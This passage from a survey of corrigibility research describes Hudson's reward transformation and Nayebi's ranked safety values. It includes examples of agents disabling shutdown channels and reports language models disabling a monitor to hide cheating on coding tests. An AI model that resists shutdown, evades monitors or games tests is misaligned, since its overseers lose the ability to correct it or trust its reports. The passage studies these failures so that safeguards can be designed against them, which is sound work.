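Q(a, refuse) is the expected total reward under the old goal if the agent takes action a, refuses all updates and keeps pursuing that goal. The last term adds a small bonus δ if the agent chooses the accepting version. The agent receives this reward when it chooses, before it acts, and gives no weight to later rewards.

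In Hudson's example, an agent has to reach a target by crossing a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. It can first detour to a button that disables such requests. Suppose the agent gets 10 for reaching the target and loses 1 for the detour, the tile triggers a request half the time, and δ is 0.1.

| What the agent does | Old goal | New goal |
|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the target and refuses requests | 10 | 10 |
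| Goes straight to the target and accepts requests | 5 | 10.1 |
| Disables requests first, with refusal as a backup | 9 | 9 |
| Disables requests first, but would accept them | 9 | 9.1 |

*Invented figures.*

The agent goes straight to the target and shuts down if the request comes. It earns the bonus for being willing to accept a request, whether or not one arrives, so it has no reason to trigger one. The request is riggable because the agent could disable it, but it gains nothing by doing so.

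This is also a counterfactual reward, but it depends on what the agent would have achieved by refusing, whereas the policy counterfactual depends on what the person would have requested. The person's actual request still takes effect.

Hudson proves that the transformation makes any goal corrigible, provided that the goal does not place value on which goal the agent has. Here "corrigible" means that the agent would choose the same actions if its goal were guaranteed to survive every approved update, which is a narrower property than the one Soares and colleagues described. Hudson also proves that, until the first request, the agent performs as well under the old goal as it did before the transformation. This second result assumes that an agent's goal affects the world only through the agent's actions.

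The agent has already received its reward by the time it acts, so it also has no reason to resist an interruption partway through. Hudson shows that, if the agent has a wide enough range of actions, any goal with this property must reward the choice of an action rather than its results.

The argument depends on refusal having no consequences. If people responded to a refusal by cutting the power, going straight to the target while refusing would be worth only 5 in the example. The new goal would then give 5.1 for going straight there and accepting, and 9.1 for disabling requests first. The agent would disable them, even though it would have accepted any that arrived. This is the frustrated operator problem again, and the designer has to prevent it by training the agent's predictions on cases in which refusal has no consequences.

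Hudson also points out that an agent has no reason to avoid preventing updates if doing so has no downside for it, so people should build the channel so that disrupting it has at least a slight downside. An agent might also block a request as a side effect of something else, or do a lot of damage before anyone makes one. The transformation relies on the original goal to keep the person informed and make a shutdown safe. In Carey and Everitt's terms, it aims at obedience and leaves vigilance and caution to the designer.

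To cover successors, Hudson lets the agent refuse updates on behalf of any agents it creates, and penalises it heavily for creating agents without the same property. This requires a list of the actions that create such agents. Hudson has no general definition of these actions, but suggests that for now the list could include training a neural network on an incorrigible goal.

In one grid experiment, an agent had to cross two tiles that could shut it down, only one of which was an approved channel. The transformed agent usually disabled the unapproved tile and left the approved one working. Agents given ordinary training, bonuses for accepting updates or a hard-coded rule to accept them almost never did this. Hudson also described the transformed goal to three language models in their prompts. The models had to pass coding tests, which was possible only by cheating, and a monitor would shut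 them down if their reasoning revealed the cheating. When told only to pass the tests and that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent with the transformed goal. Models given the transformed goal still tried to cheat in about 92 percent of cases, because the transformation changes how an agent responds to correction and not what it pursues.

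### Ranking deference above the task

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026), Nayebi rewards deference directly and gives it more weight than anything the task could offer. In the model, an assistant and a person each see only part of the situation. The assistant can send messages, and then it either proposes an action and waits, acts immediately and so bypasses the off switch, or shuts itself down. If it waits, the person either lets it act or turns it off.

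The assistant's reward is a weighted sum of five terms:

- U_1, deference, is 1 for waiting and −1 for acting immediately or shutting down.
- U_2 penalises any change in the probability that the off switch works, compared with doing nothing.
- U_3 is 1 if every message is true and −1 otherwise.
- U_4 penalises side effects, measured by how far the assistant changes what a range of other goals could achieve.
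- U_5 is the reward for the task, which lies between −B and B.

The weights α_1 to α_5 decrease down the list, with gaps large enough that a lower term cannot outweigh a higher one. For example, acting without waiting lowers U_1 by 2 and so costs 2α_1. At most, the assistant can gain 2α_3 on truthfulness, α_4 on side effects and 2Bα_5 on the task. It gains nothing on U_2, because waiting leaves the switch as it was. Waiting is therefore always better if

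α_1 > α_3 + ½α_4 + Bα_5

If B = 1 and the smallest side effect that counts has a penalty of 0.1, a designer could use the weights 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1. The agent would then lose 68 by acting immediately and gain at most 67.

Nayebi proves that every optimal policy in a single round waits for the person, leaves the switch alone, sends only true messages, minimises side effects, and does the task as well as possible within those limits. The result is exact, but much of it comes from the set-up, which assumes that the switch works when the person uses it and requires the designer to be able to recognise waiting, truth and side effects. Thornley doubted that a trained aversion to manipulation would be strong or general enough. The weights address its strength, but its generality depends on how well the terms describe every way of bypassing a person.

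The assistant can also still rig the person's answer. It gets the full deference reward for waiting, whether the person then says yes or no, so U_1 gives it no reason to influence the answer. But U_5 does whenever the task reward is higher after a yes. Among messages that are true and have equally small side effects, the assistant will then choose the ones most likely to win approval. Nayebi replies that U_4 blocks true but misleading messages if they lead towards irreversible outcomes, but it might not block a misleading message about something reversible.

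Nayebi also shows that a corrigible assistant can harm people and that a helpful one can be incorrigible. Nayebi uses Carey and Everitt's theorem to prove that the assistant does no harm on average, assuming vigilance and caution. Carey and Everitt required the agent to ensure that the person is vigilant, whereas Nayebi assumes that the person is.

A second theorem covers several rounds, in which the assistant can create other agents that inherit its five terms. It limits the probability that the assistant acts without approval, lies or causes side effects, even if it has learned the terms imperfectly. The conditions turn out to be severe. They require each of three safety margins to exceed

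2 · B_max · γ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount on later rounds and B_max is α_1 + α_2 + α_3 + α_4 + Bα_5. One of the margins is always smaller than α_4, while B_max is more than four times α_4. It follows that γ must be below 1/9, so each round can count for less than a ninth of the one before. The limit on the failure probability also multiplies the learning and planning errors by a sum of powers of 1/γ, which for ten rounds is more than 400 million. (Both figures are own derivations from the stated conditions.) The theorem therefore says little about an assistant that plans far ahead or has learned its terms with even small errors.

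If an attacker rewrites the assistant's values, the ranking no longer offers protection. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every such agent, whether it will ever violate corrigibility. An efficient check is possible over a fixed number of steps, so an operator could test an agent for a limited period and repeat the test before letting it continue.
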